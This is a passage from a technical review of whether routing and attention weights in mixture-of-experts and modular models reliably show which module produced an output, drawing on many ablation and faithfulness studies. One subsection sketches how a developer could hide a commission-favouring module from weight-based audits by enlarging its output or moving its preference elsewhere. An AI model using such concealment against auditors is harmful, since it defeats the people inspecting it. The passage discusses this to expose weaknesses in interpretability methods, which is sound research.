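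Recent language models raise the same problem. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that sometimes uses a word it has been told not to use. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over attention heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but a reader couldn't tell from the averages alone whether the model had obeyed.

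### Do attention maps help people?

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations helped 180 people predict when an image classifier would identify birds correctly. Of the nine groups of participants, five saw heat maps of important pixels, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the predictions. People with heat maps did no better than people with no explanation. Two of the other methods helped significantly. One measures how much a concept such as stripes affects the prediction, and the other describes changes to the image that would lead to a different classification.

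Despite the paper's title, the study didn't test learned attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer, and the heat maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM, which calculate importance from a trained network. The results are therefore little evidence of whether attention weights are faithful, but they suggest that showing people which parts of an image influenced a network's output may not help them anticipate its mistakes. A plot of modules names capabilities instead of locations, so it is more like an explanation by concepts. That might make it more helpful, but a wrong name could also make it more persuasive than it should be.

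### Shuffled and uniform weights over modules

In the margin example, the hotel, chit-chat and SQL modules output 0.5, −2 and 8, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Shuffling these weights among the modules gives five other assignments, and in four of them the margin stays positive, so the assistant still writes the query. But deleting the SQL module's term makes the margin negative. A decision can therefore survive most shuffles and still depend on one module, because shuffling never reduces that module's weight to zero.

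In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMoE that they had each made by merging the parameters of several specialised models. They shuffled the router's scores among the experts in one, four or all 16 layers, then asked the models 256 multiple-choice questions from the ARC benchmark. For comparison, they forced the shuffled models to use their original routes, which gave an accuracy of about 51%. Shuffling four layers lowered accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points, and shuffling all 16 lowered it by 26.6 to 32.8. Shuffling a single layer had no reliable effect.

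So the answers depended heavily on the routing as a whole, but not measurably on any one of the layers that were shuffled alone. A plot of one layer could show a strong preference for an expert even if the answer would be the same without it. The test mostly measures the effect of which experts are chosen, because shuffling the scores brings in experts that the router would have left out. Discarding only the weights of the chosen experts also hurt performance in the test from *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts*.

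The results look different when a model trains with arbitrary routing from the start. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models with 1,024 experts per layer. In their main design, each expert has a vector, and the router picks the experts whose vectors are most similar to the token's. The best version reached a perplexity of 33.93. Freezing the experts' vectors at random values raised perplexity only to 35.03, and assigning experts by a token's position, with no learned routing, raised it to 36.04. They ran each of these two variants only once, but the gaps were at least four times the usual variation between runs.

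Experts can apparently adapt to almost any consistent routing, yet a trained model may still fail if its routing is rearranged. Training a model with arbitrary routing weights therefore tests whether it needed to learn its routing, while altering the weights after training tests whether that particular model depends on them. In the version that routes by position, a plot of the weights would show only each token's position in the text, even though deleting an expert might seriously harm the model's performance.

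The same distinction applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform test, in which they trained the network with equal attention weights. If the network does well, the task doesn't require learned attention, but a network that learned to use attention may still depend on it.

Results for adapters also vary with how they were trained. *AdaMix* (2022) picks adapter modules at random during training, and cites an earlier system, THOR, in which random routing worked as well as a learned router. In *SEQR* (2025), an equal average of ten adapters did significantly worse than every method that chose among them. Those ten were trained on different tasks, so the average includes many adapters that don't suit the request. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022), which extends the system of Ponti and colleagues, includes a version that learns the routing on many tasks and then fixes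 equal weights before adapting to a new one, so any advantage over an ordinary single adapter must come from the multi-task training.

Training a version of Madotto and colleagues' system with a weight of 1/13 on every decoder would show how much the system gains from choosing among decoders.

### Different experts with similar outputs

Jain and Wallace's search has a natural counterpart in merged models. Wang, Gu and colleagues studied merged versions of DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3-MoE. In 26.5% to 54.3% of routing choices, the merged model and the specialised model it came from used different sets of experts. In these cases, the researchers took the merged model's internal state and computed the layer's output twice, once with the merged model's own routing and once with the specialised model's choices and weights.

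The two outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. The incoming experts differed from the outgoing ones, and even the most similar pair had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10. Some of the agreement comes from experts that appear in both sets, so the researchers also tried random sets with the same overlap and weights. The specialised model's choices still came closer to the merged model's output than the random sets did, by 0.11 to 0.15.

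Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and a small difference in one layer can grow in later ones. But switching the merged models to the specialised models' routes made no reliable difference to accuracy on science questions either. Two plots can therefore show different experts even when the behaviour is much the same. Both sets of routes came from trained routers, unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found by search.

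### A selector trained to hide a module

Nobody appears to have published a version of Pruthi and colleagues' test for named skill modules, but the same formula could be used. If the travel assistant had a module that favours hotels that pay commission, a developer who wanted the module to look inactive could use the formula to penalise its weight.

The first way to hide the module is to make its output larger. If training cuts the weight from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, multiplying the module's output by $\alpha/\alpha'$ leaves its contribution unchanged. A module with a weight of 0.01 and an output 50 times as large contributes as much as it did with a weight of 0.5. Under parameter mixing, multiplying the module's parameters by the same factor leaves its part of the blend unchanged. A fixed factor is exact only if the weight shrinks in the same proportion on every input, though training might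 find a good approximation. Under output mixing, an auditor could detect this by measuring the size of each module's output.

The second way is to move the preference for commission into the hotel module or the shared layers. The plot would then correctly show which module ran, but the module's name would be misleading. Removing the commission module would change nothing, so the system would seem not to prefer commission.

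*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that different domains use largely different neurons within the same expert. An expert could therefore receive the same weight for two requests that use different neurons in it.

### Which objections carry over to modules

The objection about mixed information is weaker for modules, because combining module outputs within one layer resembles the networks without an encoder, where attention weights on words were a better guide. The problem partly returns in deep models, because every later layer reads the combined output of earlier ones. A related problem arises if training spreads one capability over several modules.

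A single layer also mixes far fewer modules than a film review has words, which leaves less freedom to find alternative weights within that layer. But different sets of experts can still produce similar outputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights is stronger for sparse experts. Each expert learns only from the tokens its router sends it, so shuffling the scores makes it process unfamiliar inputs. The fall in OLMoE's accuracy therefore shows that the experts and routers depend on each other, but not that the experts have the capabilities they might be labelled with in a plot. Ternovtsii and Bilak's experts, which received their tokens by position, might fail in the same way.

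Whether an explanation has to be the only one depends on whether it is about what happened or what was needed. If the hotel and restaurant modules could each have produced the query, it may still be true that the hotel module produced it in this run, but it would be false that the assistant needed its hotel skill. Finding another mix of modules that gives the same answer refutes only the claim about need, but people often read a plot with one tall bar as showing that the module was needed.

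## Experiments in which the right module is known in advance

Altering a model's attention weights can show whether they affect the answer, but not whether the right module got the most weight, because for most text nobody knows which module is right. Some researchers avoid this problem by building tasks in which they decide beforehand which part of the input matters, which rule produces each example, or what a module should output. They then count how often the trained model matches those choices.

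These tasks are much simpler than conversation, so their error rates don't carry over to real systems. They are useful because they show which kinds of mistakes ordinary training allows and which changes reduce them.

### One relevant image among nine

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, made puzzles, each from nine small photographs. One photograph shows a car, a plane or a bird, which the model has to identify. The other eight show irrelevant things, such as frogs and ships.

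The model has two networks that are trained together. A focus network scores each image, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A classification network receives the weighted sum of the nine images and predicts the category. Training rewards correct predictions but does not include labels for which image is relevant. Pandey and colleagues count the focus as correct if the relevant image has the highest score, which would happen 11% of the time by chance.

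The trained model classified 95.0% of new puzzles correctly but focused correctly on only 79.8%, so in at least 15% of the puzzles it gave the right answer with its largest weight on an irrelevant image. Someone reading the weights might conclude, for example, that the model had used an image of a frog to recognise a plane.

These weights cover parts of the input, and a single classification network processes whatever they select, so the results apply to skill modules only by analogy. The analogy is closest for systems that learn their routing without skill labels. In those systems too, one part of the model sets the weights, another uses the resulting mix, and the training signal comes mainly from the final answer.

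### Three ways to be right with the wrong focus

To see how such mismatches arise, Pandey and colleagues replaced the photographs with points on a plane so that they could draw what each network had learned. They constructed three cases in which the trained networks reached 100% accuracy but focused correctly on only about 70% of examples.

In one case, the focus network scored two of the three relevant classes above the irrelevant points and the third below them. For examples of that third class, the weighted sum fell in a separate region, which the classification network learned to map to the correct label. The focus was correct for two classes out of three, or about 67% of examples. Simple networks that focus correctly on all three classes exist, but training didn't find them. A selector over modules could likewise be wrong about every taxi request without causing any errors, if it was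 consistently wrong.

In another case, the focus network couldn't focus correctly on every example because it could only draw a straight line between relevant and irrelevant points, and no straight line separated them. The classification network learned to compensate for the errors, so accuracy was again 100%, although focus was correct on only about 67% of examples. Longer training wouldn't have fixed the focus errors, but a more flexible focus network might have.

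The last case had a more powerful classification network, which could tell the classes apart even when all nine points had equal weight. It learned to do this before the focus network had learned to pick out the relevant points, and after that, better focus would hardly have improved the answers. The trained focus network favoured irrelevant points for three of the six classes. Modular systems often have powerful shared layers after the modules, so they may be prone to the same problem.

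### Sparser weights

Pandey and colleagues noticed that when the model gave the right answer but had the wrong focus, its weights were usually spread over several segments. They therefore tried four methods meant to concentrate the weights. The first penalizes spread-out weights. Sparsemax replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares. Hard attention passes only the top segment to the classification network. The table gives percentages.

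| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: correct focus | Points: accuracy | Points: correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 98.9 | 77.8 |
| Softmax with penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 99.1 | 77.3 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 98.6 | 77.1 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 96.2 | 71.8 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 97.3 | 12.1 |

Sparsemax and spherical softmax improved the focus by more than 11 percentage points on the photographs without hurting accuracy, but neither helped on the points. It is doubtful that concentrating the weights caused the improvement. On the photographs, the penalty concentrated the weights but did not make them correct more often. Spherical softmax made them correct much more often, though it left them about as spread out as before. A heat map with more concentrated weights is therefore easier to read, but not necessarily more trustworthy.

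The figures for hard attention on the points can't both be right if the model classified only the top segment. An irrelevant point contains no information about which of the three equally common classes is correct. A model that received the relevant point in 12.1% of examples and guessed at random in the rest would therefore be only about 41% accurate.

When Pandey and colleagues mixed the output of the focus network's last hidden layer instead of the raw segments, correct focus with an ordinary softmax rose to 86.2% on the photographs and 87.0% on the points.

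### Why softmax weights stop improving

*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) explains why the focus often stays mediocre. In the simplest version of the task, the correct class leads every other class by a margin of $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the relevant segment and $\mu$ is how strongly the classification network responds to it. A weight of 0.5 with $\mu = 20$ gives the same margin as a weight of 1 with $\mu = 10$. As the classification network strengthens its response, the loss approaches zero, so training does little to increase the weight further. The same trade-off lets a module with a small weight and a large output decide an answer.

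A different loss keeps up the pressure. The model classifies each segment separately, averages the probabilities it gives to the correct answer, and takes the negative logarithm:

$$L=-\log\sum_j \alpha_j\,p_j(y)$$

Suppose there are three classes, and the classification network gives the right class a probability of 1 on the relevant segment and 1/3 on any other. With a weight of 0.5 on the relevant segment, the average probability of the right class is 0.5 + 0.5/3, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Raising the weight to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.07. With the softmax mix and $\mu = 20$, the loss at a weight of 0.5 is already about 0.0001.

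Classifying every segment separately takes a lot of computation, so Vashisht and Ramaswamy also tried a hybrid that trains with the softmax mix first and then switches to hard attention. They measured the share of examples on which the weight on the relevant segment and the probability of the correct class were both high, normally above 0.8. With five photographs per puzzle, this share was 37.1% for the softmax mix, 59.0% for the hybrid and 62.0% for the averaged probabilities. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 75.3% with the softmax mix to 76.6% with the hybrid and 77.9% with the averaged probabilities. On social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive, the hybrid raised the share from 4.6% to 21.6%. On harder puzzles with twenty images from a larger collection, the share was about 67% for both the softmax mix and the hybrid.

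The method would probably be less effective for modules than for segments. It works for segments because an irrelevant one contains no information about the answer. An irrelevant module usually receives the same input as the relevant one, so it can learn to give the right answer itself. The loss would then favour any module that answers well alone, regardless of the skill it is named after.

### One module for each rule

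In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested modules on tasks built from known rules. In the simplest task, the model receives two numbers and the label of a rule for combining them. One rule might be $2x_1 + x_2$ and another $x_1 - 3x_2$. The model has as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. They built similar tasks for recurrent networks and for networks with attention.

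The experiments compared three kinds of selection. With learned selection, the weights depend on both the rule and the input numbers. With rule-only selection, they depend only on the rule's label, so the numbers can't affect which module is selected, but the model still learns which module to use for each rule during training. With perfect selection, the experimenters assign one module to each rule in advance. The comparison also included a single network without modules.

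Two of their measures concern collapse, in which some modules get little or no use. Let $R$ be the number of rules, all equally common, and let $p(m)$ be module $m$'s average weight. The worst-case measure is $1 - R\min_m p(m)$, which is 1 if any module goes unused. The average measure adds up how far the underused modules fall below an equal share, scaled so that the total is 1 if one module gets all the weight.

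Three further measures concern specialisation. Alignment is the distance between the table of average weights for each rule and the nearest table that gives each rule its own module. Adaptation tests whether the use of modules changes in step with the frequency of the rules. Inverse mutual information is

$$1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m;r)$ is how much knowing the module tells us about the rule. It is 0 if the module identifies the rule and 1 if it reveals nothing. Lower is better for all five measures.

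Collapse and poor specialisation are different problems, as three possible patterns with four rules and four modules illustrate:

| Pattern | Average collapse | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every module has equal weight on every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One module covers two rules and another is unused | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |

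Equal use of modules therefore doesn't show that they specialise. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) also points out that a network may use all its modules and still encode the same concept in several of them. Suppose two modules had each learned the same two rules, and the selector always used one module for the first rule and the other for the second. All of Mittal and colleagues' measures would indicate perfect specialisation. The weights would correctly show which module ran, but either module could have applied the rule.

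Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules. Perfect selection performed best in most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Learned selection usually performed better than the single network, but often only slightly. It also showed collapse and poor specialisation, and both got worse with more rules.

Rule-only selection did somewhat better than learned selection but still fell well short of perfect selection, even though its selector received only the label that should have determined the choice. Finding the relevant information was therefore only part of the difficulty. Each module also received the rule's label, so one module could learn several rules, and training did not strongly favor separating them. All three kinds of modular network could represent the perfect arrangement, but training alone didn't reliably produce it.

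Mittal and colleagues trained the networks with general, untuned settings and didn't test hard selection or penalties for uneven module use, so better training might narrow the gap.

### Separate parameters with overlapping functions

Two modules may not follow even an obvious division of labour. In Béna and Goodman (2021), *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, each of two small networks receives one handwritten digit. Together they must output one of the two digits, depending on whether both are odd, both are even, or one is odd and the other even. Each network could specialise in its own digit and pass the other network only that digit's parity.

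Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the networks and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digit each network could identify, searched for the connections that mattered most for each digit, and checked how each network's activity changed with each digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. The measure based on important connections began to rise earlier, but rose only slightly until fewer than about 11% remained.

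Skill modules in a large language model can exchange much more information than this, because each layer receives the combined output of the layers before it. Experiments on these tiny networks show that modules with separate parameters can still have overlapping functions, but they can't establish how far functions spread in a language model.

### Correct programs with wrong module outputs

A neural module network selects modules with a program instead of attention weights. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, the program runs one module to find the dogs, another to keep the black ones, and others to count each group and compare the totals. The program looks like an explanation of the answer because it names every step.

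*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether modules carry out the steps they are named after. For the photographs, the researchers supplied the correct programs, so the model couldn't choose the wrong module. Experts then drew boxes around the objects that each module should have picked out in 536 examples. The researchers call agreement with these annotations module-wise faithfulness and measure it with F1, where 1 is a perfect match. The highest possible score was 0.89, because a separate detector proposes the model's boxes and misses some objects.

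| Version | Accuracy of answers (%) | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Restricted counting, pretrained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted counting with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The version with the most accurate answers had by far the worst module outputs. Its counting module received the visual features of the objects as well as the probabilities from earlier modules, so it could do much of the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the module for finding objects gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counting module correctly returned three. A plot would have correctly shown that the "find" module ran, but it would have been a poor guide to which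 module found the objects.

The restricted counting module receives only the probabilities and the overlap between boxes, so it depends on the earlier modules to identify the right objects. Removing context from the words addresses a different shortcut. In "red car", the vector for "car" may contain information about "red", so a module that should find all cars could find only the red ones, leaving nothing for the filter to remove.

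Pretraining teaches the finding and filtering modules their own tasks, using correct boxes from another dataset. With the restricted counting module, this raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. All the changes together raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Even then, the modules were far from doing exactly what their names suggest.

In a second test, on questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues scored how much probability each module put on the right words, with lower scores being better. They used simple rules to extract training targets for the modules that find numbers and dates. Supervising the modules with these targets improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The general finding and filtering modules also improved, although the targets weren't for them.

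The choice of modules mattered here too. One module could answer a question directly from the passage, skipping all the named steps. In a version that had to learn its programs without examples, removing this module improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Subramanian and colleagues also argue that if a step has no module of its own, other modules have to perform it. Without a sorting module, for instance, the module that should find every touchdown has to find the longest one by itself.

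Better module outputs sometimes helped with unfamiliar questions. When trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, the text model scored 78.3 with module supervision and 32.3 without it. But in the tests on photographs, the version with the worst module outputs tended to generalise best.

Module-wise faithfulness is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a module called "find dogs" doesn't find the dogs, an explanation that relies on its name is wrong. Even when the module does find them, a later module might not use its output, so the annotations test whether the name is accurate but not whether the answer depended on the module.

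### Separate outputs for each expert

An expert's output can also be hard to identify after the selector has chosen correctly, because a layer usually sums its experts' outputs. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested a design that keeps the outputs separate in *Mixture of Wide Experts*. Each expert reads the whole input but writes to its own fixed part of the output vector.

Mankash and colleagues used a controlled task with 32 hidden causes. Each cause makes certain bits likely in a 256-bit string and certain bits likely in a 128-bit string. The model must predict the shorter string from the longer one, which requires inferring the cause. They compared the new design with a standard mixture of experts and with a network that has no experts. The new design and the standard mixture each had 32 experts, four of which ran at a time.

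All three networks predicted the entire shorter string correctly about 6.0% of the time. This sounds poor, but the bits are partly random. Each string has eight bits that are on with a probability of 0.95 and 120 that are off with a probability of 0.98. Even a model that always knew the cause would therefore get every bit right only

$$0.95^8\times0.98^{120}\approx5.9\%$$

of the time. All three networks had evidently learned to identify the cause almost perfectly, including the one without experts.

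The two selectors were also about equally informative. Knowing which experts ran gave 2.97 units of information about the cause in the standard design and 3.01 in the new one, out of a possible 3.47. But the new design concentrated the information about each cause in fewer parts of the output vector. When Mankash and colleagues set a group of four numbers in that vector to zero, the damage affected fewer causes in the new design.

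This separates which experts the selector chooses from where the result appears. Two models can choose experts equally well, yet one can be much easier to inspect afterwards. However, the comparison doesn't show that the weights are a better guide to each expert's contribution in the new design. The groups of four numbers correspond to experts in that design but are arbitrary in the standard one, so setting a group to zero in the standard design isn't the same as removing an expert.

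Keeping the outputs separate also doesn't ensure that the selector learns anything useful. In a second task, the new design had to reproduce a string of bits organised into 16 clusters, one of which was active in each example. Mankash and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty for using the experts unevenly.

| Strength of penalty | Strings reproduced exactly (%) | Information about the cluster (maximum 2.77) |
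|---|---|---|
| None | 97.25 | 0.009 |
| 0.0001 | 97.44 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 96.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 94.67 | 0.31 |

Without a penalty, the choice of experts carried almost no information about the cluster, even though the model reproduced 97% of the strings exactly. The model apparently sent nearly every example to the same two experts and did much of the computation in its shared layers. A weak penalty made the routing far more informative. Stronger penalties spread each cluster over more experts, which made the routing less informative again and reduced accuracy.

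### Training without known answers

A developer can apply sparsemax, the hybrid training method, a restricted design or a weak balancing penalty without knowing the right module for any example, but it is hard to tell whether the change has worked without that knowledge. In Mankash and colleagues' second task, accuracy barely differed between informative and uninformative routing. In Subramanian and colleagues' study, the most accurate answers on photographs came with the worst module outputs.

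One solution is to choose the training method on a task with known answers and then use that method elsewhere. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The models had 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. Falke and colleagues measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that were in its most common language, averaged over all the experts.

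The most important choice was how much text the balancing penalty covered at once. If it covered a single passage, which was in one language, it pushed that language's words towards all 32 experts. If it covered up to 64 passages, experts could specialise and still get equal use overall. Models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, also made better predictions when the penalty covered more passages. But when Falke and colleagues trained the small models on ordinary text, prediction quality didn't indicate which settings had produced more specialisation in the eight-language test.

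The test also gives a reason to be cautious about what counts as the right module. Forcing every token to use its own language's experts gave worse predictions than learned routing. The best results came from applying the rule only to the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language and letting the model route the rest. Digits, punctuation and names occur in many languages, so there may be no right expert for them. Skill labels could have the same problem if they assign a hotel module to every word of a reply about hotels.

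If labels are available, they can train the selector directly. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\log p_{x,e_x}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_{x,e_x}$ is the router's weight on the expert assigned to token $x$. Unlike the label loss in Madotto and colleagues' dialogue system, this directly penalises a low weight on the right expert, though it assumes that each token has only one. In a one-layer model trained on 50 kinds of fact, accuracy was comparable to that of other training methods in most settings. Correct weights may therefore cost little, but the loss doesn't check what the chosen expert has learned.

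Naming the modules reliably requires some labels. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) proves, for its own setting, that unlabelled data can't determine which expert belongs to which task, but labelled data can under certain conditions.

The labels can come from outside the system's own conversations. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained their modules on a different dataset and annotated only a few hundred examples to check the result. A developer of the travel assistant could pretrain the SQL module on an existing collection of questions and queries, then annotate a sample of conversations to check it. That sample would have to include unusual requests, because a module can fail on rare inputs. In Subramanian and colleagues' best version, the module for finding objects scored 0.71 on dogs, which were common in the data, but only 0.05 on safety pins.

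## Removing modules and comparing the effect with the weight

Anyone with a model's parameters can remove a module and measure the damage, even without knowing which module is the right one. If the weights are a good guide to which modules produced the output, removing a heavily weighted module should usually do more damage than removing a lightly weighted one. Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly on mixture-of-experts language models.

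### An audit of three language models

Engmann and colleagues tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers choose among 60 or 64 experts per layer. The models run eight, four and six of these experts per token, respectively. For each test, the researchers took 200 positions in Wikipedia text and ranked the experts active at each one. They set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero at that position, recorded how much the model's loss rose, and then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 nats means that this probability fell by about 10%.

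The audit mainly targeted the practice of deleting experts to save memory. Developers often use statistics collected over a large body of text to choose which experts to delete. Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by four of these statistics: how often the router picks an expert, its average weight when picked, the average size of its output, and how much that size varies. They tested each statistic at five layers in each of three models, for 60 comparisons in total. None of the statistics passed their test for predicting the damage from deleting an expert at any layer.

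In a second experiment, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by their weights at the token itself. This experiment is more relevant to plots of module weights, which show the weights for a particular input, not averages over a corpus. The table gives Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means that removing the expert with the highest weight did more damage on average.

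| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | −0.114 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.164 | 0.231 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.014 | −0.031 | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.098 |

Engmann and colleagues count only the result for OLMoE's last layer as significant.

### The result for OLMoE's last layer

Even that result fails the rule the researchers set for the corpus statistics, which required two tests to agree. The paired t-test checks whether the average difference in damage is distinguishable from zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences, so a few extreme positions influence it less. To allow for the number of comparisons, the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20 for the corpus statistics in each model, giving 0.0025, and by 5 for the weights, giving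 0.01.

For the weight at the token in OLMoE's last layer, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.0013, but the Wilcoxon test gives 0.019, which is above 0.01. A corpus statistic, the variation in an expert's output size, had a very similar effect in Qwen's last layer, with a d of 0.222, a t-test p-value of 0.002 and a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.036. Engmann and colleagues dismissed that second result as noise because of its Wilcoxon value. Both results pass if the Wilcoxon threshold is 0.05 and both fail at the corrected thresholds, so there is no consistent reading in which the weight at the token passes and the corpus statistic fails.

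### A weak relationship or none

Engmann and colleagues also argue that the positive result rules out a lack of statistical power, since it came from the same number of positions as the others. But one success doesn't show that the test usually succeeds. With 200 positions and a true d of 0.2, the t statistic would centre on

$$0.2\times\sqrt{200}\approx2.83$$

whereas a p-value below 0.0025 requires about 3.06. The t-test would therefore detect such an effect only about 41% of the time, or 59% of the time at the threshold of 0.01. With a true d of 0.1, the chance at the stricter threshold would be about 5%. Requiring the Wilcoxon test to agree can only lower these figures. It would take about 380 positions per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 at the stricter threshold.

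The researchers acknowledge that their intervals are wide, and claim only that no corpus statistic has a reliably positive effect. They also say the signs are inconsistent across layers, as they would be if there were no effect. But the values in the table are positive in 13 of 15 comparisons for the weight at the token, and in 14 of 15 for the average size of an expert's output. If the 15 comparisons were independent and there were no effect, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. They may not be independent, because they use the same text, but the pattern looks more like a weak relationship than none.

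It is very weak, though. The average of the 15 values for the weight is about 0.08. If the differences in damage followed a normal distribution, this would mean the expert with the highest weight mattered more than the one with the lowest at about 53% of positions. The comparison also favours the weights, because it uses the two ends of the ranking. Two experts in the middle would presumably be harder to tell apart.

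The audit covers only experts that the router had chosen, so it provides no evidence against the choice itself. In the model from *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, replacing the chosen experts with random ones raised perplexity by 1,667%, far more than discarding their weights did. A plot may therefore show fairly reliably which experts had any part in the computation but still be nearly useless for ranking them.

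### Weights and the size of an expert's contribution

The weights did predict how far an expert moved the model's hidden state. In Qwen, Engmann and colleagues compared each expert's weight with how far the hidden state moved when they removed that expert. In every layer they tested, the rank correlation across the 60 experts was between 0.56 and 0.74.

Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because the distance equals the expert's weight times the size of its output. Distance and weight would correlate positively even if output size were unrelated to weight.

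The distance predicted effects later in the network less well. Its correlation with a measure of the change's effect on the model's word scores was 0.08 in Qwen's first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the later layers tested. In OLMoE, this correlation strengthened only in the last layer. Growth in the average distance does not by itself explain why the weights did best in OLMoE's last layer. The distance grew about 41-fold from the first layer to the last in OLMoE, but it grew by a similar factor in Qwen without a comparable result.

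There is a reason to expect a weight to carry some information about what its expert does. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) show that training pushes a router and its experts in related directions. Let $r_i$ be the vector that the router uses to score expert $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be one of the vectors through which the expert reads its input. When the router sends a token with hidden state $x$ to the expert, the gradients of the prediction loss are

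$$\nabla_{r_i}L=\gamma_i\,x,\qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}L=\delta_{i,k}\,x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both vectors therefore move along $x$, though not necessarily by the same amount or in the same sense. An expert that the router leaves out gets neither update. Over many tokens, the router's vector and the expert's input vectors build up from the same history, so a token that gets a high score should also produce a strong response inside the expert.

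Ahrac and colleagues found this pattern in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B, using the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. But they standardised the scores and responses separately for each expert before combining them. Their result means that an expert tends to respond more strongly when its own score is higher than usual. Someone reading a plot instead compares two experts on the same token.

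They also tested whether the experts use the information the router responds to. In one layer of OLMoE at a time, they kept the choice of experts and the weights fixed but removed the router's direction from the input to each chosen expert. For comparison, they removed each of 32 other directions derived from the same expert. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for the other directions. So the routing and the expert's computation depend on some of the same information. But the router's direction was the most damaging of the 33 to remove in only one layer, so an expert also relies on information that its weight doesn't reflect.

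Penalties for using experts unevenly can weaken the connection between the router's scores and what each expert has learned. The usual penalty sends a gradient to every router vector on every token, including those of experts that weren't chosen. Ahrac and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models with a billion parameters each, one with this penalty and one with another balancing method. The penalty made the router vectors nearly three times as similar to each other, with average cosine similarities of about 0.6 instead of 0.13 to 0.32. The more similar the vectors are, the less the differences between scores depend on what each expert has learned.

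This doesn't explain the differences between the models in the audit. OLMoE's developers used a penalty ten times as strong as Qwen1.5-MoE's, yet OLMoE had the larger effect in its last layer. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the penalty's effect.

### Removing seven of eight experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's experts at once, starting with the expert with the highest weight. They used 500 positions for each combination of layer and number of experts removed. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats.

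| Layer (of 16) | One removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

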